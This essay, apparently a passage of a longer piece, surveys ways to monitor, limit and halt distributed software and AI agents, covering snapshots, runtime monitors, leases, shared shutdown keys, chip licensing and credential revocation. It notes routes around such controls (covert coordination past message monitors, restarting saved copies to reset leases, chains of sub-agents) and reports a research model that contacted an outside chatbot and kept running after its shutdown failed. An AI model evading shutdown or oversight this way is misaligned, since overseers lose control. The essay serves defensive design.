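Hans Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) shows how difficult control can become when controllers have different information. Two controllers act in turn on a single number, which starts at a random value. The first measures the number exactly and can shift it, but incurs a penalty for every shift. The second can act without penalty and must bring the number as close to zero as it can, but its measurement of the shifted number contains random noise.

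If a single controller had all the information, the best strategy in a problem of this kind would be linear, meaning each action would be a fixed multiple of what the controller observed. Witsenhausen proved that when the information is divided, a nonlinear strategy can do better than any linear one. The first controller in effect uses the number to send a message, pushing it to one of a few widely spaced values that the second controller can tell apart despite the noise. In a standard test case, where lower scores are better, the best linear strategy scores 0.96 and the best known strategies score about 0.17.

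Tripakis notes a similar effect among supervisors, which can pass information to one another by allowing or blocking events that others observe. Closing every message channel between two programs therefore may not stop them from coordinating, and an overseer who records only their messages may miss the coordination.

### Taking a snapshot of a moving system

Auditors face a version of the same problem when they add up what several agents hold. Suppose agents A and B each have 100 units of money. An auditor checks A's balance and finds 100. A then pays B 30 units, and the auditor checks B's balance and finds 130. The total appears to be 230, although there were never more than 200. If the auditor checks A just after it has paid and B before the money arrives, the total comes to 170.

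K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a solution in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985). Their method needs neither a shared clock nor a pause in the work. An agent that starts a snapshot records its own balance and at once sends a special message, called a marker, to every agent it can send to. An agent that receives a marker for the first time does the same. After recording its balance, each agent also records the money that was in transit, which is any money that arrives from another agent before that agent's marker does.

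| Step | What happens | A has | B has | What the snapshot includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A starts the snapshot and sends B a marker | 100 | 100 | A's balance: 100 |
| 2 | A pays B 30 | 70 | 100 | |
| 3 | B, not yet aware of the snapshot, pays A 20 | 70 | 80 | |
| 4 | The marker reaches B, which sends one back | 70 | 80 | B's balance: 80 |
| 5 | The 30 reaches B | 70 | 110 | |
| 6 | The 20 reaches A | 90 | 110 | In transit from B to A: 20 |
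| 7 | B's marker reaches A, and the snapshot is complete | 90 | 110 | |

The snapshot adds up to 100 + 80 + 20 = 200, the correct total. It leaves out the payment of 30 because A recorded its balance before paying and B recorded its own before receiving. The marker keeps these two records consistent because it travels ahead of the payment, so B is notified of the snapshot before the 30 arrives.

The method assumes that messages between any two agents arrive in the order sent and that none are lost. Every agent must also follow the procedure and report honestly, and someone must collect the results. An agent that ignores markers, or that nobody knows about, makes the total incomplete.

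### Lasting and passing conditions

The state in the snapshot never existed, because by the time B's balance fell to 80, A had already paid out 30 and no longer had 100. But that state could have existed if B had paid slightly earlier, and neither agent could have told the difference. Chandy and Lamport proved that the recorded state always lies on some possible path from the system's actual state when the snapshot began to its actual state when the snapshot ended.

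This is enough to detect any condition that lasts once it becomes true, such as a deadlock, in which two agents each wait forever for the other to act first, or a group of purchasing agents having committed more than 1,000 units in orders that nobody can cancel. A snapshot will show any such condition that holds when the snapshot begins, and any such condition it shows will hold by the time it ends. An auditor who takes snapshots regularly will therefore find every lasting condition, though only after it has arisen.

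A snapshot can miss a condition that holds only briefly. Fifty units were in transit at once after step 3, but the snapshot shows only 20, so an auditor using it to look for moments with more than 40 units in transit would have missed this one. The snapshot can also raise a false alarm, since it shows A with 100 while B has 80, which never happened. If the purchasing agents can cancel orders, their total may rise above 1,000 and fall back between two snapshots, and neither snapshot would show it.

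Agents can keep a log of every change instead. Robert Cooper and Keith Marzullo showed in 1991 how an auditor can use such logs to check whether a condition held under at least one possible ordering of events, or under all of them. This method catches conditions that held only briefly, but it can take an enormous amount of computation. If twenty agents have each gone through ten states, the auditor may have to consider 10²⁰ combinations. A simpler defence is to prevent the excess, as local quotas do.

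### Watching AI agents from outside

Snapshots and supervisors work only when every part runs the same protocol, and no one can impose a protocol on AI agents that belong to different companies and individuals. Outsiders have to rely mostly on the traces that agents leave with banks, websites and cloud providers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems, external to the agents, that would make these traces more useful by attributing actions to particular agents and people. These systems would also shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

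Agent identifiers are central to the proposal. An identifier labels a particular agent and can include further information, such as who is responsible for the agent and whether anyone has certified it. It would let a bank and a supplier establish that they had dealt with the same agent, so they could combine their partial records, which mean little separately.

An agent can omit its identifier unless the services it uses require one. An agent can also change without its identifier showing it. Sidik and colleagues' system, for example, split one agent into two behind a single address.

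Activity logs record what an agent did, when, and with which tools. A company that hosts agents can keep these logs. In an earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues suggested that providers of computing power and online tools could collect some of this information for agents that people run on their own machines. Each provider would see only part of an agent's activity. A cloud company knows that a program is running but may not know what it buys, while a payment firm sees the purchases but not the instructions behind them. Combining the records would reveal more about the agents, but also more about their users' private affairs.

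Parts of this infrastructure now exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests so websites can verify where they come from. In August 2025, developers in the Ethereum community proposed a standard called ERC-8004, which would let agents join a public registry on a blockchain and build up a record of feedback. Registration is voluntary, and one owner can register many agents, so such a registry helps honest agents prove who they are but does not reveal the agents that stay out of it.

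*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents. For 12 of them, the researchers found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached a usage limit. Four products that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and the automations that customers build with n8n. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop all agents at once. By default, most of the 30 did not tell the people and websites they dealt with that they were AI.

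These figures are based on public documentation, so some of the products may have undocumented controls. The index covers products rather than running copies, so a regulator can use it to identify agents with no documented stop control, but not to find out how many copies are running or where.

Incident reports fill some of the gaps after something has gone wrong. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects incidents from news coverage. Some laws also require operators to report serious incidents. Public databases are more likely to include visible, newsworthy harm than small losses spread across many agents and owners, which the individual victims may not recognise as one event.

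*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also spreads the work of auditing over many parties. It divides an AI system's written reasoning into segments, and a mixture of programs, language models and human experts vote on whether each segment is sound. Voters stake money and lose some of it if they judge badly. Under the design's assumptions, the result is reliable even if 30% of the participants are malicious. In tests, the system's verdicts were correct 72.4% of the time. When a group of agents failed, it found the original cause in 70% of cases, compared with 54–63% for standard methods, which tend to pick whichever agent acted last. Because more than a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, such a system is better suited to choosing cases for closer inspection than to deciding by itself which agents to cut off. Any audit of written reasoning is also limited because the written steps may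 not reflect what led to an agent's actions.

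## Keeping limits in force while software rearranges itself

The quota of 50 each protects the purchasing agents' shared budget only while there are twenty of them. If a twenty-first agent joins under the same rule, the quotas add up to 1,050. The same happens if one agent splits into two specialists, as agents in Sidik and colleagues' system can, and each keeps a quota of 50. The group can then overspend even though every agent obeys its local rule.

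For software that changes its own parts, a safety boundary has to be a condition that holds before, during and after every reorganisation, however many parts there are. A suitable condition for the purchasing agents is

quotas of current agents + commitments left by departed agents ≤ 1,000.

The second term is there because somebody still owes the money for an agent's orders after the agent leaves. In the table, a twenty-first agent joins, and then one of the original twenty leaves after committing 35 units of its quota.

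| Step | Quotas of current agents | Commitments left by departed agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty agents hold 50 each | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Each gives up 2 | 960 | 0 | 960 |
| The new agent receives 40 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| An agent with a quota of 48 leaves, having committed 35 | 952 | 35 | 987 |
| The new agent receives the 13 unspent units | 965 | 35 | 1,000 |

The total stays within 1,000 even if the process stops between steps, because one agent gives up quota before another receives it, as in the demarcation protocol.

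If an agent crashes and nobody can find out what it had spent, the group has to count its whole quota as spent, so any unspent units are lost. Zhu and Wang similarly quarantine a payment whose outcome is unknown. Backups can also lead to double spending. An owner who restarts a departed agent from an old copy also restores its record of 13 unspent units, which another agent now holds. The owner's bank can prevent this by permanently lowering the limit when the agent leaves.

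Transfers of quota involve only two agents at a time, so no agent needs a full list of members. Joint decisions do require one, because agents can't tell whether a majority has agreed without knowing who the members are. Groups of servers often make such decisions with Paxos, a family of protocols for agreeing on a common sequence of commands. The traditional way to change the membership requires the old group to have a single leader and a majority of working servers. *Asynchronous Reconfiguration for Paxos State* presents a protocol that can move to a new set of servers without agreement on a single leader.

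### Choosing a safe moment to replace a part

Replacing a running program is harder than moving quota, because other programs may be in the middle of interacting with it. *The evolving philosophers problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) proposed a general method for making such changes while leaving the system in a consistent state. *A Hierarchic Architecture Model for Dynamic Reconfiguration* (Wermelinger, 1997) explains the method step by step.

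The method treats a system as a set of parts that start transactions with one another, such as a request for payment and the reply. A part is passive when it has finished every transaction it started and will not start another. It must still answer requests, since otherwise the parts that sent them could never finish their own transactions. A part is quiescent, and therefore safe to replace, when it is passive and has no requests left to answer, so every part able to send it a request must be passive too.

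Suppose twenty agents use one payment service, and the operator wants to replace that service. A program called a configuration manager signals the service and all twenty agents to become passive, and waits for each to confirm. It then disconnects the old service, removes it, creates the new one and connects it. Finally, it signals every component to resume.

The freeze spreads to more programs when one request triggers another. In one of Wermelinger's examples, two clients reach a server through two intermediaries and a manager, so replacing the server requires making all six programs passive. A variant of the method stops programs outright once they are idle. Here it blocks only the manager and the server, and new requests queue until the change is complete.

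Replacing a part while it is idle can still cause errors. *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency* (Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a website whose portal gets a security token from a login program and passes it to a processing program, which then asks the login program to verify it. The login program is idle between the two requests. If someone replaces it then with a version that uses different encryption, the new version will reject a valid token. Quiescence prevents this, but the portal and the processing program have to stop work during the change. The paper proposes a less disruptive condition called version consistency, which requires each transaction, together with all the smaller ones it sets off, to use only the old version of a part or only the new one.

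All these methods rely on every transaction ending within a bounded time and every part cooperating. Twenty owners may not accept a common configuration manager, and an agent waiting weeks for a supplier's answer can hold up the change for everyone. Baresi and colleagues also assume that the new version works correctly. Choosing the right moment to replace a program prevents damage from the replacement itself, but the new program may still overspend.

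### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers who cannot prove that a complex program is safe can keep a simpler one ready to take over. This design, the Simplex architecture, is a form of runtime assurance, which means enforcing safety while a system runs. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program works but cannot prove that a fast one does. They can still use the fast program if a verified layer lets it rearrange the items but not add, alter or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead.

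Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller is based on the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which airlines had relied on for more than 25 years. Under its normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions the secondary controller can handle.

The simple controller has to take over while it can still prevent a violation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting from it, can keep the system within its limits from then on. Suppose a purchasing agent has a quota of 50 units and a standing order that adds 5 units a day and takes three days to cancel. At 40 units the agent is still within its quota, but it is too late to cancel, because three more days bring the total to 55. The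 highest recoverable total is 35. A monitor that checks once a day must cancel the order whenever it finds a total above 30, because the order will add 5 more units before the next check.

The recoverable states of a real machine are rarely so easy to calculate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that any safe switching rule is limited by how well those states are known. A designer who overestimates them will switch to the simple controller too late, and one who underestimates them will interrupt the complex controller needlessly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller does not have to match the complex one's abilities. For a purchasing agent, the simple controller could cancel unnecessary orders and buy nothing.

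None of this works if the complex program can alter the monitor or the simple controller. Software that rewrites its own code, such as the "hyperagent" that can change how it improves itself, therefore needs a monitor outside the code it can rewrite. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a separation on a single chip. A hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, kept a neural-network controller apart from the monitor, the backup controller and the connections to the sensors and motors. The neural network could therefore propose movements but not carry them out. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a wheeled rover, the backup prevented faults that the neural network would have caused.

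Separate virtual machines can still fail together. According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), a safety analysis must also cover shared sensors, power supplies, processors and memory. In the case of the purchasing agents, an agent's owner may be able to alter a monitor that the agent cannot. If a bank refuses excessive payments, neither the agent nor its owner can override the refusal.

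Mehmood and colleagues extended Simplex to groups with no central controller. Each agent has its own monitor and simple controller, which use only the states of the agent and its neighbours. When a safety condition involves two neighbours, each is responsible for half of it. An agent returns to its complex controller only when it is far enough inside the safe region to stay there for several steps, which prevents constant switching between controllers. They tested the design on a flock of robots, a group of ground vehicles and a small power grid.

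The whole group also provably stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state and every agent follows the design. The proof covers identical agents, and in the flock each agent must accurately sense the positions and velocities of those nearby. The guarantee would no longer hold if an agent without a monitor joined, so a group that relies on it has to check agents before admitting them.

### Returning to a permitted state

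Simplex guarantees nothing if a faulty update or corrupted memory has already put the system in a state that its simple controller cannot handle. *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1974) showed that a group of machines can recover from any state by following local rules. A system is self-stabilising if, from any starting state, it reaches a legitimate state in a finite number of moves and then moves only between legitimate states.

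One of Dijkstra's examples is a ring of machines that take turns. A machine whose turn it is holds what Dijkstra calls a privilege, and a state is legitimate if exactly one machine holds it. Take three machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2, each of which stores a value from 0 to 3. Each can read the value of the machine before it, and machine 0 reads machine 2. They follow these rules:

- Machine 0 holds the privilege if its value equals machine 2's. When it moves, it adds 1 to its own value, going from 3 back to 0.
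- Machines 1 and 2 hold the privilege if their value differs from that of the machine before them. When they move, they copy that machine's value.

Suppose an error leaves the ring in state (0,2,1). Machines 1 and 2 both hold the privilege, because each has a different value from the machine before it (2 differs from 0, and 1 differs from 2). Machine 0 does not hold it, because its value of 0 does not equal machine 2's value of 1.

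| State | Who holds the privilege | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| (0,2,1) | Machines 1 and 2 | Machine 1 copies 0 |
| (0,0,1) | Machine 2 | Machine 2 copies 0 |
| (0,0,0) | Machine 0 | Machine 0 adds 1 |
| (1,0,0) | Machine 1 | Machine 1 copies 1 |
| (1,1,0) | Machine 2 | Machine 2 copies 1 |

A single move leaves one holder, and the turn then passes around the ring. If machine 2 had moved first, the state would have become (0,2,2), with machine 1 as the only holder. No machine had to read the state of the whole ring or detect that anything was wrong. Dijkstra had heard that this method was coordinating two computers in a working system within weeks of its discovery.

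However, a self-stabilising system can violate a limit before it recovers. If the privilege is the right to place an order, two agents hold it in state (0,2,1), and both may order before the ring corrects itself. The ring recovers from (0,2,1) in one move, but it can need two from (0,2,0), where all three agents hold the privilege, and longer rings can need more. Like the recovery of Ohnemus and colleagues' platoons, self-stabilisation suits conditions that a system can break briefly without lasting harm, such as having exactly one coordinator or an accurate list of members, but it cannot protect a spending cap by itself.

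Recovery also depends on fixed rules. The machines can start with any values, but machine 0 must keep its special rule and the others must keep theirs. Software that rewrites those rules can lose its ability to recover.

### When communication links come and go

Robots that move in and out of range keep changing which of them can communicate. Many methods for dividing a safety condition among robots assume fixed links, and their calculations can jump when a link appears or breaks. Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies*, avoid this by making each link's influence fade with distance. If two robots are a distance *r* apart and their communication range is *R*, the link has the weight

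*e*^(−1/(*R* − *r*)) when *r* < *R*, and 0 otherwise.

The weight falls smoothly to zero as the robots near the edge of their range, so nothing changes suddenly when the link breaks. The method expresses each shared condition with barrier functions, and neighbours exchange messages to adjust how they divide it. The robots also restrict their movements so that the network never splits into groups that cannot reach each other.

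Cheng and colleagues prove that the robots avoid collisions, keep the network connected and get close to their target. In a simulation, five robots travelled past seven obstacles. One pair came into contact, another pair lost contact and later regained it, and all five arrived safely. The proof assumes that a safe movement always exists and that each robot can instantly obtain the results it needs, including how well connected the whole network is.

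The robots can preserve their links by staying close together. Purchasing agents have no similar way to prevent a network failure, so their limit must hold even through a complete split, as it does with quotas. Cheng and colleagues also keep the same five members in the group throughout, so their proof covers changes in connections but not in membership.

### Code that nobody can check in general

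Testing each new version before it runs is an obvious precaution for software that rewrites its own code, though no test can give the right answer for every program. Under Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can always determine whether a program has a given property of behavior, as opposed to a property of its code, unless every program has that property or none does.

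No test can determine, for every program, whether it will stay within a quota. For any program *h*, we can write a purchasing agent that runs *h* and then orders 60 units. The agent exceeds its quota of 50 if and only if *h* finishes. A test that could always predict whether an agent will exceed its quota could also determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

Baresi and colleagues prove a similar result for live updates, even when the old and new versions both work correctly. In their example, a program calculates *g*(*g*(2)), which must equal 0, by calling another program, *g*, twice.

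| Version of *g* in use | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Old version for both calls | *g*(2) = 0 | *g*(0) = 0 |
| New version for both calls | *g*(2) = 1 | *g*(1) = 0 |
| Old version, then new | *g*(2) = 0 | *g*(0) runs *h*, then returns 0 |

The new version runs *h* only when it receives a number other than 1 or 2, which never happens if it handles both calls. If the update happens between the calls, it receives a 0, and the calculation finishes only if *h* does. No algorithm can determine, for every *h*, whether it finishes. The program *g* is idle at the moment of the update, so waiting until *g* is idle does not solve the problem.

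These results apply to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so an algorithm could in principle examine all its possible states, but there are usually far too many.

An operator can, however, avoid having to judge every possible program by accepting only changes that belong to a class it knows how to check. It then refuses all others, including some harmless ones. Version consistency, for example, restricts when a change may happen. An operator can also restrict what may change, for instance by letting an agent revise its list of preferred suppliers but not the code that sends payments. A more flexible rule would accept any new code that comes with a formal proof of safety. A simple program can check such a proof, even though no program can find one in every case.

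Checking actions instead of code avoids Rice's theorem. Sha's verified layer checks only the output of the fast sorting program, and a bank can likewise refuse an order for 60 units whatever code produced it. This works when a single action reveals the violation. It is less useful against an agent that misleads suppliers, because the bank sees only ordinary payments.

### European and American rules for products that change

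Regulators have to decide how much a product may change after they or an outside assessor have approved it. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, an independent body must assess any safety component "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary. The automation company Pilz (2023) gives 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation's requirements become mandatory.

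The regulation, as adopted in 2023, also limits self-evolving control systems. They must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Before sale, the manufacturer must consider the hazards that could arise when the machine's behaviour evolves as intended.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is open to dispute. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it covers trained models even if they stop learning before deployment, because their behaviour evolved during training. Under this reading, most machine-learning components in machinery would face the stricter requirements. Intertek sells product assessments, so it stands to gain from this reading. A narrower reading would cover only systems that keep learning in use.

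The regulation also defines "substantial modification", which covers physical or digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects the definition to have a significant impact on people who alter machinery, because they will have to assess the risk.

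The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers obtain approval in advance for changes to their devices. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. Under guidance for AI-enabled devices that the FDA issued in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

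The European limits on task and movement apply to a machine's behaviour however its software changes, while an FDA plan applies to the changes themselves. Neither regime covers the purchasing agents, but both approaches could be used for them. A European-style rule would forbid any agent to order outside an approved range, whether or not it had split in two. An FDA-style plan might allow an agent to split if a test confirmed that the two new quotas added up to the old one. The behavioural limit would still apply after a reorganisation that nobody had predicted, but someone must be able to state the limit precisely and enforce it. The plan can require tests for harms that are hard to express as a limit, but only for changes that its author included.

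## Stop mechanisms built into distributed software

Even a well-chosen limit may be incomplete, so people also need a way to halt the software. Designers can build one into each part in two basic ways. With a broadcast stop, the part runs until it receives an order to halt. With a lease, it has permission to run for a short period and halts when the period ends unless someone has renewed the permission.

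### Orders to stop and permissions that expire

A broadcast stop can reach the twenty purchasing agents in a second or two, without a central sender, if each agent passes the order to the agents it is connected to. The order needs a digital signature, since otherwise anyone could halt the group with a forged message. But an agent that has lost its connection never receives the order and keeps buying. The sender also can't tell an agent that has halted from one that is still running but whose replies are getting lost.

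Leases avoid both problems because halting does not depend on a message getting through. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced them in 1989 for computers that keep temporary copies of shared files. If a file server lost contact with one of these computers, it only had to wait for that computer's lease to run out before letting someone else change the file.

The length of the wait depends on the clocks. If a lease lasts *T* seconds and a part's clock may run slow by a fraction *ε*, the part halts within

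*T* / (1 − *ε*)

seconds of its last renewal. For a 60-second lease and a clock that may run 1% slow, this is 60 / 0.99, or about 60.6 seconds. The part must start timing when it requests the renewal. If it started when the reply arrived, and the reply took 20 seconds, it could run for 80.6 seconds after the renewal service had signed.

With leases, a long enough failure of the renewal service halts every part, including those that are working properly. The table assumes that each part requests a renewal once a third of its lease has passed.

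| Length of lease | Longest a cut-off part can run, with a clock 1% slow | Length of outage at which the first parts may halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10.1 seconds | About 7 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 60.6 seconds | About 40 seconds |
| 1 hour | 60 minutes 36 seconds | About 40 minutes |
| 1 day | 24 hours 15 minutes | About 16 hours |

An operator can use both mechanisms, so that a broadcast quickly halts the parts it reaches and the lease halts the rest. Until all the parts have stopped, quotas cap what each agent can spend.

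Someone who can block messages can keep a system running if it stops only on command, but can shut it down if it runs on a lease that must be renewed. A lease is therefore the better choice where a failure to stop is more dangerous than an unwanted shutdown.

### Sharing the power to renew

Whoever renews the leases can halt the system by not renewing them. Owners who don't want one party to hold this power can require a threshold signature, which is valid only if enough key-holders help make it. If a renewal needs five of seven key-holders and three refuse, the other four cannot renew, and every lease runs out. Each part of the system checks one combined signature against one public key, so it does not need to know who signed.

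If *k* of *n* holders must sign, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can halt the system and any *k* can keep it running. Raising *k* makes the system easier to halt on purpose, but also more likely to halt by accident. The last column below assumes that each of seven holders is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Refusals that halt the system | Time per year when too few holders are online |
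|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 7 | Practically none |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | About 11 seconds |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | About 18 minutes |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | About 18 hours |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | About 25 days |

Real failures are often not independent. If three of the seven rent servers from the same cloud company, a single outage there has the same effect as three refusals.

People cannot sign something by hand every minute, so each holder would run a program that signs automatically and would switch it off to refuse. Alternatively, the holders could sign a permission once a day, and an automatic service could issue 60-second leases under it. A refusal might then take a day to have an effect.

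Sharing the switch also creates new ways to misuse it. Any three holders can threaten to halt the system unless the others meet their demands. If only two holders want it stopped, the other five can keep it running even when the two have good reason.

### Copies and sub-agents

Leases limit how long a group of agents can run only if each helper's lease ends no later than its parent's. Otherwise, an agent with 5 seconds left could start a helper with a fresh 60-second lease, that helper could start another just before its own lease ended, and the chain could continue forever without a single renewal. With this rule, all of an agent's descendants halt by the time its own lease ends.

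*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual version of this rule. When a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, revokes the agent's authority, every credential derived from that authority also becomes invalid, including those of sub-agents. The principal then need not find each sub-agent or rely wholly on the agent's cooperation. This works only where banks, suppliers and other services check the credentials.

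Agents with short leases can still be identified and have their history preserved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours giving each agent a permanent identity record with short-lived, narrow permissions. Its design also distinguishes suspended agents from retired ones and keeps the records of both, so an investigator can find out what a halted agent did.

An owner can get around an agent's lease by restarting a saved copy. If the owner saves the agent with 40 seconds left on its lease and restarts it a week later, its internal timer still shows 40 seconds, and the owner can repeat this with the same copy. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) treats such rollbacks together with replacement and forking, in which one agent becomes two. One remedy is to require a new lease at every start, tied to a random number generated for that start,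 so that an old lease no longer matches. But whatever generates the number and checks the lease must be outside the saved copy, or the owner will restore it too.

### Putting the check out of reach

Like the monitor in a Simplex design, a lease check has to run where the agent cannot alter it, such as in a hypervisor or on separate hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes Sentry, an NVIDIA design that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. NVIDIA states that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its permitted boundary.

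Some researchers have proposed building the check into AI chips. In 2024, James Petrie published a design for "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. Manufacturers could add this to some existing chips through a firmware update, which changes the low-level software that operates the chip. The chip must verify its firmware, reject older versions and store data securely, and public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 can do all three. Someone with physical access could still defeat the check, but Petrie argues that this might take expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

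Petrie's 2025 design would make tampering harder by putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip. Each block checks the licence independently, and random numbers prevent anyone from reusing an old licence.

A chip licence would work even on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. But it would halt everything on the chip, harmful or not, and would not affect chips bought without the mechanism. Whoever signs the licences would also have a power much like the hidden hardware shutdown in Buterin's blockchain example. Requiring several signatures would reduce that danger.

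### Actions that continue after the program stops

Stopping a program does not always stop the work it started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has reserved something with an outside provider and placed a message in a queue. Its operator receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's credential and sees that the program has exited. But the message is still in the queue, and a program on another machine can use it to complete the transaction. Two common protocols for AI agents, MCP and A2A, treat cancellation as a request, so a confirmation does not prove that all the work has ended.

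In the proposed remedy, a central ledger first retires the agent's current permission so that no one can issue new permissions under it. Each provider then sets up a fence, a check that refuses any further action under the old permission, and reports what it accepted before the fence was in place. Finally, a coordinator compares the messages providers have sent with those others have received. Without this comparison, two providers could both truthfully report an empty queue while a message was travelling between them. Chandy and Lamport's snapshots record money in transit for the same reason.

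The procedure returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and an indeterminate result never counts as a success, however long the wait. Stopping a helper that serves two owners outright would interrupt the second owner's work, so the helper may continue, but only under the second owner's permission.

Zhu and Wang tested the idea on simulated delayed actions, without real providers. The delayed action went through in all three runs that relied only on cancelling it or retiring the permission. Two runs that also used fences blocked it, as did one run with a restart and one with an out-of-date process. Fences also help when a computer pauses an agent just after the agent checks its lease and resumes it after the lease has ended, because the provider checks the permission again when the order arrives.

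Some providers offer no way to query an action, refuse it or confirm its outcome, so the procedure cannot certify that work sent to them has ended. There are also consequences that no stop mechanism can reverse. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes, for example, that revoking access cannot recall information that has already reached its recipient.

### OpenAI's central halt system

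A company that runs all its own machines can send a stop order to all of them. OpenAI's *Control Room* does this across the company's research infrastructure, halting a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, a trade-off that OpenAI accepts just as the designer of a lease does.

The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, which can be much longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a way to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until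 someone stopped it by hand.

A lease would have helped if it could be renewed only when there were no unresolved alerts. A 60-second lease of this kind would have ended the run about a minute after the alert, even with the automatic shutdown broken. An ordinary lease would not have helped, because the model's machines were still in contact and a renewal service would have kept renewing it. The drawback of tying renewal to alerts is that every false alarm would also halt the run.

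### Three ways to stop a machine

Factories have long had to decide what state a machine should stop in. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that emergency shutdown systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The last column of the table applies these categories to a purchasing agent.

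| Category | What happens to a machine | Equivalent for a purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts is cut at once | The host ends the program immediately |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and the power is then cut | The agent cancels spare orders, and the host then ends the program |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | The agent stops buying but keeps running |

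An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts the power at once, or category 1, which stops the machine under power and then cuts it. The choice depends on the machine's risks. Category 0 is not always safer. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time without power, whereas a powered brake can stop it quickly. A crane that holds steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the current stops. However, category 1 relies on the controls still working.

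The agent in the earlier example, which had to cancel a spare order before shutting down, needs a category 1 stop. A lease can allow for this by expiring in two stages. After 40 seconds without a renewal, the agent loses the right to place orders but can still cancel them. After 60 seconds, the host ends the program even if the agent has not finished. The agent can cancel orders even while cut off from the group because cancelling needs no coordination.

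### Driverless cars that stopped in the road

Engineers call the safe state of a driverless car its minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car that drives without a human on standby must be able to reach this condition by itself. It may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane, depending on the fault and the road.

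Moving a vehicle to a safe stopping place can be dangerous. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally safer than staying in a traffic lane, but the car's software had not correctly identified what had happened.

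Even when stopping is safe for each car, many stopped cars can block traffic. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights or in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo suspended its service. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of failed signals.

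Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they got through 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds, which delays it by a few seconds. The power cut produced a surge of these requests across the fleet, and the backlog delayed some of the answers.

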